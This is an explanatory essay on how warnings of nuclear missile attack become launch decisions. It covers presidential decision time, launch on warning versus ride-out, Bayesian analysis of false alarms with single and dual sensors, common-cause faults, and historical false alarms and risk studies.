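# Decision delays and multi-party confirmation in responding to warnings of attack

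## How a warning becomes a decision to respond

The United States and Russia watch for missile attack with satellites and radars, which can detect an attack before the first warhead lands. The American system dates from the early 1960s, when new radars made it possible to get about fifteen minutes' notice of a Soviet strike, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified records. A government that receives a warning can respond at once, wait for more evidence, or require other people or sensors to confirm the warning before it responds. Designers of software that reacts to alerts on its own have the same options. People have studied these options longest in nuclear warning, and most of the public literature concerns the United States.

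Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack is already under way, as opposed to signs that someone is preparing one. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening, whatever its cause. Decision time runs from when a decision-maker learns of a warning to when a given response is no longer possible. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures between a warning and an order.

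### From launch to launch

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former Minuteman missile crew officer, reconstructed the American procedure for responding to an attack by Russian land-based missiles, which take roughly half an hour to arrive. He measured time in minutes from the Russian launch.

At minute 1, an American infra-red satellite detects a missile's hot exhaust. The data go at once to several command centres, including NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), whose commander advises the president on nuclear options. By minute 4, the warning crews there must rate their confidence that a nuclear missile threatens the continent as none, medium or high.

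A STRATCOM instruction from 2011, since released, makes it clearer what the crews do in those minutes. Hayes (2026) summarised it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The instruction divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking a launch out of background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out from the missile's direction and location whether it threatens American interests, and notification means passing the result to the command centres. The drafters conceded that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

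Medium or high confidence triggers a call to the president, between about minutes 4 and 9, while staff connect advisers to an emergency conference. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers among the participants. But according to Blair, advisers have sometimes failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

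At about minute 9 or 10, the STRATCOM commander describes the threat, sets out the response options and their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and recommends one. Blair allots about a minute for this briefing. Between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, providing the evidence American procedure requires from a second, physically different kind of sensor. The president, who alone can give the order, deliberates until about minute 17.

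The remaining steps follow a set procedure. The president tells a war room in the Pentagon which option to execute, and the war room checks the president's identity against a set of codes. Between minutes 18 and 20, it sends an order half the length of a tweet, containing the launch time, the chosen option and the unlock codes. Missile crews authenticate the order, target and unlock their missiles, and send the launch signals by minute 22. The silo-based missiles then launch over about five minutes and cannot be recalled. Russian warheads begin to detonate between minutes 27 and 30.

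### How many minutes belong to the president

The president's share is what remains after a subtraction:

decision time = flight time − time to notify − time to execute

With Blair's figures and the earliest impact at minute 27, this gives 27 − 9 − 10 = 8 minutes. Other published figures are both lower and higher. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have "at best 2-3 minutes". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) reports that analysts estimate less than 10 minutes. Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives "at most twelve", citing a 2012 commission of the disarmament group Global Zero.

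Much of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Blair's timeline gives the president seven minutes if one counts from the end of the briefing, eight from its beginning, and as many as thirteen if the call reaches the president at minute 4. A president who waited for the radars to confirm the attack before deciding would have only two to seven minutes left, depending on when in their five-minute band the radars did so. The low end of that range is close to Lewis's figure, which excludes the time analysts spend ruling out a false alarm. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, includes the time the president spends absorbing the briefing.

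The time needed for execution is also uncertain. Brown gives two minutes for launching silo missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, while *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) uses a launch sequence of at least five. In the declassified record, analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas put the crews' part at 11 minutes, plus four for decoding and transmitting messages, but Blair, who served in a launch crew in the early 1970s, told the National Security Archive that it took three at most. Every minute spent on execution leaves the president one less to decide. None of these figures comes from a real attack, and much of the operational detail is still secret, so "eight minutes" is best read as "less than ten minutes".

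Missiles fired from submarines close to shore leave less time for a decision because their flight is shorter. Defence officials reported in 1981 that the first strikes on the command network could come 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface, and that no combination of systems and procedures could complete the assessment, the decision and the sending of the order in that time. Blair puts the time needed to notify the president at four to nine minutes, so the missiles would hit the command network before the president had heard of the attack. The United States has improved its command network since, but Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast to escape detection throughout their flight.

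Officials have long disagreed about whether a few minutes are enough. In 1961 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, assured a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, convene the president and senior officials, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and much of the missile force. Pentagon analysts wrote in a 1978 study, also in the Archive's collection, that a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

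### Launch on warning, ride-out and de-alerting

The procedure Blair describes makes it possible to launch on warning, which means ordering retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. The main alternative is ride-out, which means absorbing the reported attack and deciding on retaliation only afterwards. A president can choose ride-out when the warning arrives, even with every missile ready to fire.

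De-alerting changes the weapons, or the procedures around them, so that nobody can launch them for a set period after an order. Brown lists proposals ranging from pinning open the safety switches in Minuteman silos, to piling several metres of soil on the silos, to storing warheads apart from their missiles. In the subtraction above, de-alerting makes the time to execute longer than the flight time, so launch on warning is no longer possible for those weapons.

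The terms for these postures are used inconsistently. During the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically, as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used "launch under attack" to mean a slower response that waited for confirmation of the attack. The Canadian Pugwash Group complains that STRATCOM and members of Congress have used the phrase imprecisely, possibly at times to confuse. Science for Peace's *No Launch on Warning* records a usage of "launch on warning" that includes a pre-emptive strike on an enemy who seems to be preparing for war. Two people arguing about whether a country has "launch on warning" may therefore mean postures that differ in launch time by a missile's whole flight, or in whether there has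 been an attack at all.

Successive administrations have kept the ability to launch on warning while declaring that American deterrence does not rely on it. Ronald Reagan took this position in his directive on nuclear planning, and added that Soviet planners should remain strongly uncertain about what the United States would do. Critics describe missiles kept ready for such a launch as being on "hair-trigger" alert. STRATCOM rejects the phrase because it ignores the safeguards and deliberate steps that come before any launch. Gronlund (2015), in *U.S. Plays Word Games in Statement about Alert Level of Nuclear Weapons*, called that kind of answer evasive because the missiles can be launched within minutes. Both descriptions are accurate, since STRATCOM is describing the steps before a launch order and the critics are describing how quickly the missiles can launch after one.

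### A process that loops

A timeline that ends in a launch can suggest that the system will launch unless someone stops it. Michael Hayden, a retired general, encouraged that reading when he said that the system "is not designed to debate the decision", as quoted in NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016).

The fullest official-side reply came out of a request from Congress, which in its defence act for 2019 called for a study of ways to give the president more time. The Pentagon commissioned the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre. Its team interviewed 33 current and former officials and other experts, then tried out its ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises. In the result, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, divide any decision to use nuclear weapons into three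 phases:

- **Situation assessment:** finding out what is happening, from warning sensors but also from intelligence, military reporting and the state of world politics.
- **Developing and evaluating courses of action:** producing options, some of them without nuclear weapons, and weighing them with the president.
- **Directing the force:** turning a decision into authenticated orders and getting them to the crews.

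Chambers and colleagues object to the usual view that each phase leads automatically to the next, citing an earlier account by Blair as an example. They describe the first two phases as alternating, because a better grasp of the situation changes which options make sense, and that raises new questions about the situation. The third phase may never begin. Advisers usually confer before anyone calls the president, and many of these conferences end without the president's involvement, some because the participants conclude that the warning was false. Even a confirmed large attack makes a launch decision possible, but not the default.

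This seems right as a description of the whole range of nuclear crises. Chambers and colleagues think the most likely reason for an urgent decision is an enemy's use of nuclear weapons in a regional war, where the pressure to respond would build over hours or days and officials could repeat the loop many times. But they concede that looping is easiest when time pressure is low. Blair's half-hour allows perhaps one loop, when the radar data arrive while the president is already deliberating. The conveyor belt model describes that case fairly well, although the president can still choose not to continue.

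### Two ways to be wrong

James Winnefeld, an admiral who once commanded NORAD, reduced the problem to whether the attack is real and whether the president orders an immediate response. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) describes the outcome of each combination as follows.

| | President launches at once | President does not launch |
|---|---|---|
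| **Attack is real** | Retaliation as planned | Failure to respond in time |
| **Attack is not real** | Nuclear war begun by mistake | Close call |

A rule can prevent the disasters in the top right and bottom left cells. One is launching against an attack that is not happening, which is the extreme case of inadvertent escalation, where someone escalates a conflict because of an error and would not have done so with correct information. The other is failing to respond in time to a real attack. If the evidence stays the same, requiring more proof before a launch makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. This trade-off matters when a president is uncertain, and Winnefeld, who had watched many exercises, thought it highly likely that a president would still be uncertain in the decisive minutes.

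Sensor crews face the same trade-off between speed and false reports. Under the STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analysed, the relation between a warning system's performance and its rate of anomalous reports is adjustable, and the military sets it differently for different users. Commanders in a war zone, whose troops may have very little time to react to a short-range missile, have chosen the fastest possible reports and accept more false ones, because a false alarm that sends soldiers into shelters does little harm. Warning of an attack on the United States itself must be "unambiguous", even though some of the same satellites serve both purposes.

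Chambers and colleagues define the first error more broadly than Winnefeld does. They think a launch in response to a wholly imaginary attack is extremely improbable. They worry more that in a real conflict, leaders short of time will misread what the enemy has done or intends, and order strikes that are disproportionate or that set off an unforeseen reaction. If they are right, false alarms are not the only reason to wait, because extra minutes also help a president understand a real attack.

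### Why silos set the clock

The harm from responding too late depends on what the attack would destroy. According to the IDA team's analysis, a president must choose between using weapons and losing them when a warning shows that the weapons are under threat, nobody can move them to safety, and there is a way to fire them first. Missiles in silos meet all three conditions because their locations are fixed and the system around them exists to permit a prompt launch. Bombers can take off and, unlike missiles, turn back. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and the crew of one that came under threat could take measures to protect it.

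In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin to fire at about minute 35, after the Russian warheads have begun to land. A president who decides by minute 17 saves silo missiles from destruction but gains almost nothing for the submarines. As early as 1970, Paul Nitze, a veteran American official, reasoned that if silos became vulnerable, the United States could build a first-strike capability, adopt launch on warning (which he thought "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis) or give up land-based missiles and move entirely to sea.

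Even for silos, the pressure varies with the size of the attack. A strike on a few silos would leave hundreds of others, and Chambers and colleagues expect strong pressure only from a massive strike that looked likely to succeed. Falcone and colleagues go further, citing simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of silo missiles would probably survive a first strike. A country with submarines at sea that lets the half-hour pass therefore risks losing part of its land-based force, but it can still retaliate.

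After an attack, the United States might be unable to order retaliation. Submarine crews need a valid order, and an attack could kill the president or cut the communication links that would carry the order. Winnefeld expected it to be very difficult to get an executable decision from a successor. A president who feared this could feel pressed to decide within minutes, even if every American missile were on submarines at sea.

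## How to calculate whether waiting is worth its cost

Winnefeld's table distinguishes between two errors, launching against an imaginary attack and failing to respond to a real one. It doesn't show how much proof a president should want before launching, which depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, given all the evidence so far. Let C be the cost of responding to a false alarm, and L what a country loses by waiting if the attack is real. A president who launches before impact faces an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and a president who waits faces an expected loss of p × L. Launching is the better choice only if its expected loss is smaller, which means that

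p / (1 − p) > C / L

The left side is the odds that the attack is real. If C is 100 times L, the odds must be better than 100 to 1, so p must exceed 99%. A ratio of 10 would lower the threshold to 91%, and a ratio of 1,000 would raise it to 99.9%.

L is easy to overestimate because it excludes the deaths caused by the enemy's warheads, which land whether or not the president launches. It covers only what an earlier retaliation would have saved, mainly the silo missiles and the certainty that someone can still give the order. Submarines at sea make L smaller. C, by contrast, includes a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened.

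### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the prior probability of an attack, meaning the probability before any alarm sounds, is 1 in 100,000 for each period of watching. Each of two sensors detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 out of every 1,000 periods without an attack. C is 100 times L.

Out of 100 million such periods, a thousand would contain an attack, and a single sensor would detect 990 of those. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms in the periods without an attack. Only 990 of its roughly 101,000 alarms would be real, so one alarm makes an attack about 1% likely. The probability is this low, even though the sensor catches 99% of attacks, because attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

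Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in one step:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the attack is real ÷ chance of it if not)

For one alarm the fraction is 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990, which turns odds of 1 to 99,999 into odds of about 1 to 101. A second alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again, provided that the two sensors fail independently. Both sensors then detect 980 of the thousand attacks and give a false alarm together in about 100 of the 100 million periods, so two alarms make an attack about 91% likely.

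That 91% is still below 99%. Launching has an expected loss of about 9 times L, compared with 0.9 times L for waiting. A president who always launched when both sensors agreed would do about ten times worse on average than one who never launched before impact.

The probability of an attack after an alarm depends as much on the prior probability as on the sensors. In a crisis, the prior might be 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm would then make an attack about 50% likely.

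| Evidence | Prior 1 in 100,000 | Prior 1 in 1,000 (crisis) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, second sensor yet to report | 1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 91% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, 10% of false alarms strike both sensors | 9% | 91% |
| One alarm, second sensor finds nothing | 0.01% | 1% |

The bottom row shows the reason to wait for a second sensor even when the first alarm is cause for serious concern. After one alarm during a crisis, a president faces about a 50% probability that the attack is real. Once the second sensor has had time to detect an attack, that probability rises to 99.9% if it also gives an alarm and falls to 1% if it doesn't, assuming the sensors are independent.

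Requiring both alarms raises the share of real attacks that the system misses from 1% to 2%, because either sensor can fail to detect one. Each additional miss adds a loss of only L, since the country can still retaliate after the warheads land. With independent sensors, the requirement also cuts the number of false alarms that reach the president by a factor of a thousand.

### When one fault trips both sensors

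The factor of a thousand holds only if the two sensors' false alarms are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly independent checks fail together, such as an error in a computer that processes the data from both sensors. If 10% of each sensor's false alarms come from faults that affect both sensors, joint false alarms occur in about 10,000 of the 100 million periods instead of 100, while the number of detected attacks stays at 980. The probability that a double alarm is real falls from 91% to about 9%.

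Even if far fewer than 10% of false alarms strike both sensors, a double alarm can be much less reliable. If one in a hundred does, a double alarm is about 47% likely to be real. Independent sensors so rarely fail together by chance that even an uncommon shared fault can cause most of the joint failures. Improving either sensor does little to fix this problem, and adding a third that depends on the same computer doesn't help at all.

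In the crisis column, shared faults lower the probability of a real attack after two alarms from 99.9% to 91%, below the 99% threshold for launching. Whether a president would be right to launch after two alarms in a crisis could therefore depend on whether the warning system has shared faults, which the president can't tell from either report.

### What a few more minutes are worth

So far the example has treated the evidence as fixed once the alarms have sounded. In practice, analysts go on checking, and false alarms tend to fall apart under examination. Suppose that they expose half of the remaining false alarms every four minutes and never wrongly discredit a real attack. Then an alarm that survives the checking becomes more credible:

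odds after t minutes = starting odds × 2^(t/4)

After twelve minutes, about 12 of the 100 joint false alarms by independent sensors remain, along with all 980 real attacks, so the probability of attack has risen from 91% to about 98.7%. It would pass 99% after a little over thirteen minutes, but would reach only 97.5% within the roughly eight minutes the president has in Blair's timeline.

With shared faults, the probability that a double alarm signals a real attack starts at 9% and would take about forty minutes of checking to reach 99%. The missiles would arrive before then, so checking during their flight could not justify a launch at this ratio of costs.

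Waiting does no harm as long as the president can still launch, and he or she incurs L only when decision time runs out. It therefore makes sense to use all the available time, even for a president who intends to launch at the end of it. In the example, such a president would avoid seven out of eight mistaken launches by waiting twelve minutes.

The assumption that warnings of real attacks are never discredited is optimistic. Analysts who expect false alarms may explain away a true one, and they probably feel the most pressure to do so when they would otherwise have to tell a president that a nuclear war has begun.

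### Cheap responses need less proof

The same rule leads to very different decisions when a mistaken response would do little harm. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to alert a superior now or wait for the next signal. An alert sets off a prepared response, such as sending a fleet to sea, which is far less harmful than a mistaken nuclear launch.

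In each time period, the model uses the new signal to update the probability of each possible state of the crisis, then projects those probabilities forward to estimate when an attack might come. It compares the expected loss from issuing an alert now with the expected loss from issuing one at each later time. If a later alert has a lower expected loss, the analyst waits for another signal and repeats the calculation.

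Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to the ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American listening stations had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, and naval intelligence took their radio silence to mean that they were still in home waters. The model treats silence as evidence of the carriers' location, with an 80% chance of hearing nothing if they are at home or in the open Pacific and a 20% chance if they are near China. Each half-day of silence therefore raises the probability that the fleet is at sea and heading for Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies.

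The model generated an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, although it never rated an attack there as likely. Even on 6 December it put the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5%, and it rated Manila Bay a much more likely target throughout. It generated the alert because Blum and Paté-Cornell had set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from an unannounced strike. With C/L that small, a low probability was enough to meet the decision rule.

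In the model, the alert was also delayed for several days, because an earlier one would have cost more and achieved nothing extra. The fleet at Oahu needed two days' notice, and the Japanese carriers needed at least four and a half days to get there. The model also gave later costs less weight, because American commanders wanted to put off the outbreak of war while their forces trained and prepared.

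This is a useful demonstration of the method but weak evidence that it would have worked in 1941. Blum and Paté-Cornell already knew where the carriers had gone. They found no record of how commanders weighed a missed alert against a needless one, so they set those weights using what they call "the authors' sense of history". They also assume that war was certain, so an alert in their model can be premature but never false. That assumption would be badly wrong for missile warnings, where most alarms are for attacks that never come.

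The model does carry over well in one respect. It keeps a running estimate of how reliable each source is and treats reports from the same source as connected, so ten silent half-days from a broken listening station count as no more evidence than one. This is a practical way to avoid counting a common-cause failure as a series of independent confirmations.

### Nineteen thousand years, or ten

Several false alarms at NORAD around 1980 prompted Marsh, then a US Navy lieutenant, to estimate more directly how often such alarms might lead to a launch. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compared a policy of launching on a report from one type of sensor with one that required confirmation by a second type.

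She first calculated how much time the president would lose by waiting for a second sensor to confirm the attack. If the missiles were land-based and the order took three minutes to execute, the president would have about 20 minutes without waiting for the second sensor, and about 17 if that sensor was slow. These times are longer than Blair's, partly because she allowed only a minute or so for each conference. If the missiles came from a submarine, the president would have two and a half minutes at best and none if confirmation came late, so waiting could eliminate the option of launching.

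Marsh estimated the frequency of false alarms from NORAD's own count of its conferences. NORAD called a missile display conference when a sensor showed a possible threat, and a threat assessment conference if the threat still seemed real after that. If it was confident the threat was real, it called a missile attack conference, which brought in the president. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held 43 to 255 display conferences a year about possible threats, six threat assessment conferences in all, and no missile attack conferences. Marsh treated the six as false alarms in a single system and rounded the rate to one a year.

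If an alarm from one sensor were enough to start an accidental war, the expected time until such a war could be as short as a year. Marsh called this a lower bound because the alarm would also have to last long enough to convince a president.

If two sensors had to agree, an accidental launch would require a second false alarm to start within 27 minutes of the first, so that the two overlapped for the three minutes needed to launch. At one false alarm a year, the probability of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, and the expected time until an accidental launch is about 19,467 years. For missiles from submarines, the window is nine minutes and the expected time is about 58,400 years. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under the two-sensor policy.

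The conclusion follows only if the two sensors fail independently, which she assumed. If 10% of false alarms affected both sensors, a double false alarm would occur about once every ten years, or about once a century if 1% did. The figure of 19,467 years is therefore an estimate of how rarely two unrelated faults coincide, which are less of a danger than faults that affect both sensors.

Marsh's data give a reason to worry about related errors. In all six cases, the sensor site reported no sign of a launch when NORAD asked, so the errors had arisen between the sensors and NORAD's displays. According to Marsh, data from most of the warning radars reached the other command posts only after NORAD had processed them. A fault at NORAD could have affected data from more than one type of sensor. Checking with the site, as the crews did, is a good defence against this kind of fault, and Marsh credited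 people in the loop with preventing worse outcomes. But her calculation left out human error, sabotage and crises.

### An annual risk of inadvertent war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), the most ambitious of these studies, estimates the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a mistaken warning, in both calm and crisis. The estimate comes from a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how smaller failures combine into a large one. In the tree's simplest branch, war occurs if a serious false alarm leads to a missile attack conference, which then leads to a decision to launch. The yearly rate of war along that branch is the yearly rate of serious false alarms multiplied by the probabilities of the other two steps.

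Since nobody knows most of these quantities, Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from the ranges. They assumed that:

- false alarms arrive at random and at a constant average rate, still at the level of 1977 to 1983
- a US–Russian crisis has a probability of between 0 and 6% a year, most likely 2%, and lasts 13 to 30 days
- Russian warning systems and procedures work much like the American ones
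- during a crisis, a single-sensor alarm that nobody can explain in time counts as serious evidence of attack

In their preprint, which differs in detail from the published article, the mean probability of inadvertent war is about 2% a year and the median about 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never mistake a false alarm for a real attack in calm times, the mean falls to about 1% and the median to 0.3%.

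With the assumed frequency and length, crises in the model fill about half a day in an average year, yet they account for roughly half of the risk. The main reason is the fourth assumption, that only the rarer, more serious alarms count in calm times, while in a crisis any of the dozens or hundreds of single-sensor alarms that occur each year could be enough.

That assumption has some basis in practice. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's earlier finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified high confidence. A tense crisis could therefore in effect replace the second sensor. This would be a mistake in the worked example, where a crisis multiplies the odds of attack by about 100 and a second independent sensor by 990. During a crisis, the probability of attack is 50% after one alarm and 99.9% if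 a second sensor confirms it.

Time enters the model through a formula for false alarms that nobody has yet explained:

share still unresolved = e^(−w/y)

Here w is the decision time, y is the average time needed to expose a false alarm, and e is about 2.72. Barrett and colleagues put y between one and six minutes, most likely three and a half. (The worked example's halving time of four minutes corresponds to a y of 5.8 minutes, near the slow end of that range.) With no time to decide, all false alarms would remain unresolved. Eight minutes would reduce that share to 10% at the most likely value of y, or to between 0.03% and 26% across the range.

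The model's best estimate of the time available to respond to a warning of submarine missiles is close to zero. Barrett and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if submarines stayed so far from the other side's coast that their missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones. The median risk fell from 0.9% a year to 0.5% if one country did this credibly, and to 0.3% if both did. They also tested keeping both countries' forces at lowered alert half of the time, which roughly halved the risk. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a false alarm during lowered alert cannot cause a launch.

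The weakest inputs are the probabilities that a leader would launch. For crises, Barrett and colleagues knew of no relevant case, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm times they had one case, in 1995, when Russian leaders considered a response to what turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket and decided against it. From that one case, their statistical method gives an average launch probability of about 33%. Both numbers seem very high for a decision to start a nuclear war on uncertain evidence. The final result is multiplied by these probabilities, so if the true figures were a hundred times lower, the risk would be roughly a hundred times lower too.

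History leaves the yearly probability of an inadvertent war uncertain. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one would be surprising, at the usual 95% standard, only if that probability were above 8%. The record is therefore consistent with a true risk of 2% a year or of 0.002%.

Barrett and colleagues' estimate differs from Marsh's partly because they classify the same six conferences differently. Marsh counted them as failures of a single system, since no sensor site had confirmed a launch. Barrett and colleagues describe threat assessment conferences as alarms that a second sensor has corroborated, and model them that way. They then discount them by the small chance of promotion to a missile attack conference, but their model still starts these events much closer to danger than Marsh did, who assumed they would need a one-in-19,000 coincidence to become dangerous. On this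 point, Marsh's reading better fits the record she describes. Giving a wide range, as Barrett and colleagues do, is still more honest, because Marsh's single figure does not show the assumption it depends on.

### The effect on deliberate attacks

The analysis so far covers only mistaken launches. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, with which Barrett and his co-authors were affiliated, cautions against recommending the measures they tested before also analysing how those measures affect the risk of intentional nuclear war. An enemy who knows that a country will wait may find a first strike more attractive. This is the best argument against a policy of waiting, but the decision rule for a single alarm omits it because the rule treats the prior probability of attack as fixed.

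The worked example can at least show how much a known policy of waiting would have to encourage attacks before it did as much harm as it prevented. Suppose that a deliberate attack and a mistaken launch are equally bad, since each starts a nuclear war, and that ten attacks are expected per million periods. With independent sensors, a policy of launching on two alarms causes one mistaken launch per million periods, so waiting would do as much harm as it prevented if it raised the number of attacks from ten to eleven. With shared faults, there are about a hundred mistaken launches per million periods, and attacks would have to rise from ten to about 110. The case for waiting is therefore quite fragile if the sensors are truly independent, but strong if they share faults.

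### Inputs nobody knows

Military organisations have, or could collect, some of the missing numbers: how many false alarms occurred, how long each took to explain, and how many affected more than one sensor. These figures would improve the calculation most, particularly the share of faults that affect both sensors. NORAD has released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues, and comparable Russian figures are not public.

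Other inputs cannot be measured. No large nuclear attack has ever been observed, so the prior probability of one can't be estimated from past frequency. No one knows whether a given president would launch on a false alarm, and the president may not know either. The ratio C/L compares the harm of an avoidable war with the harm of a weaker retaliation to a real attack, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it.

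One can still run the calculation backwards to find how likely an attack must have been before the alarm to justify a launch. With C/L at 100 and the sensors of the worked example, the answer is about 1 in 11 after one alarm and about 1 in 10,000 after two independent alarms. If 10% of false alarms affect both sensors, the answer after two alarms is about 1 in 100. A president cannot know the prior to within a factor of ten, but may well be able to say whether an attack had seemed as likely as 1 in 100 an hour earlier.

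## How to confirm that a warning is real

The probability that a warning is real depends on which checks it has passed and whether a single fault could have made them all fail. Chambers and colleagues list three American checks. First analysts interpret the sensor data, then a second kind of sensor has to confirm the event, and then a conference assesses the threat. Analysts also weigh the political situation. A government could also ask the suspected attacker. Chambers and colleagues don't list this check, but the United States and Russia have channels that would allow it.

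### What analysts can rule out

Infrared satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also detect many harmless sources of heat, which crews have to dismiss. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a run of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), American crews held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about harmless events or adjustments to the sensors, and 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 and 69, respectively.

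Staff at NORAD's underground headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, check whether a warning has a harmless cause. In Marsh's 1985 account, one group calls the sensor site to ask whether its own screens show a launch. Others check whether the object is one of the 4,000 or more already in orbit, whether the sun has been active, and whether intelligence reports help explain the signal. These checks detect false warnings caused by natural heat sources, falling space debris, and faults that arise after the data leave the sensor.

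Crews have three or four minutes to judge whether a warning is real, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, which argues for taking missiles off alert. It adds that in two false alarms, crews reportedly took eight minutes to sort out confusing data and lost their posts for taking so long. If so, crews have a strong reason to reach a verdict before they understand the data.

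Judging whether a warning is real depends largely on the pattern of the supposed attack. Marsh considers a mass launch easier to judge than a single missile, because a warning of many missiles strongly indicates a real attack, while a warning of one could come from a natural phenomenon or a failed component. This reasoning fails when the false data come from software written to imitate a mass launch, as they did in 1979.

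### A second kind of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the requirement that two sensors working on different physical principles both report an attack. For example, satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars track the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud can fool an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, an early-warning radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles in October 1960 and sent NORAD to its highest alert. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. The United States had no infrared warning satellites then. If it had, they would have detected no engine exhaust, which would have been good evidence that the radar was wrong.

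Confirming a satellite warning by radar takes several minutes, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. According to Marsh, satellites detect a land-based missile about two minutes after launch, and radars detect it three to seven minutes after computers have evaluated the satellite detection. In Blair's timeline, the radar reports come later. An attacker can lengthen the wait by using a flattened trajectory, which keeps the missile out of the radar's view for longer.

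In one declassified case, the lack of a second report stopped an alarm from going higher. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom described the incident to Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the duty officer should have called a higher conference that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. He considered it but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

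Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its high confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He also recalled that another radar had reported a track with high confidence a few weeks earlier. That report had been accurate, but the object was falling space debris. A sensor can therefore work correctly and still cause a false alarm. The check that helped in October was weaker than dual phenomenology, because two radars could have tracked the same debris. Satellite data showing no launch would have been better evidence.

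Dual phenomenology, the use of two different kinds of sensor to confirm a warning, can establish that a missile is in flight, but someone still has to work out where it is going. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski that the predicted impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The missiles and their exhaust were real, and a radar would have confirmed them even though there was no attack.

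### The threat conference

If a detection still looks threatening, the duty officers at several command posts hold a conference to compare their information. In 1980 these posts were NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon's command centre and that centre's alternate in Maryland. Comparing information can reveal a fault that affects one post's screens or one communication line. A threat assessment conference also brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Marsh writes that NORAD's commander reports high confidence at this stage only if more than one family of sensors has confirmed the threat.

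Each conference adds little delay, perhaps a minute, but a threat assessment conference also prompts bomber crews to start their engines and flying command posts to prepare for takeoff. These precautions are reversible, so they need much less proof than a launch does, but an adversary may see them. After the false alarms of June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether another could start a chain reaction if Soviet duty officers saw signs of the American alert. An unnamed official replied that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

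A conference adds little if everyone in it is looking at data from the same computer. It may also go wrong if the people judging the warning must also respond to it. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping these two jobs under separate commanders. Nobody they consulted disagreed, though they found little or no formal study of the question.

### Political context

The political situation affects the prior probability of an attack, and considering it takes almost no time because analysts already know it. The State Department has said that an American attack assessment considers the apparent intent of the attack "in the context of the international situation".

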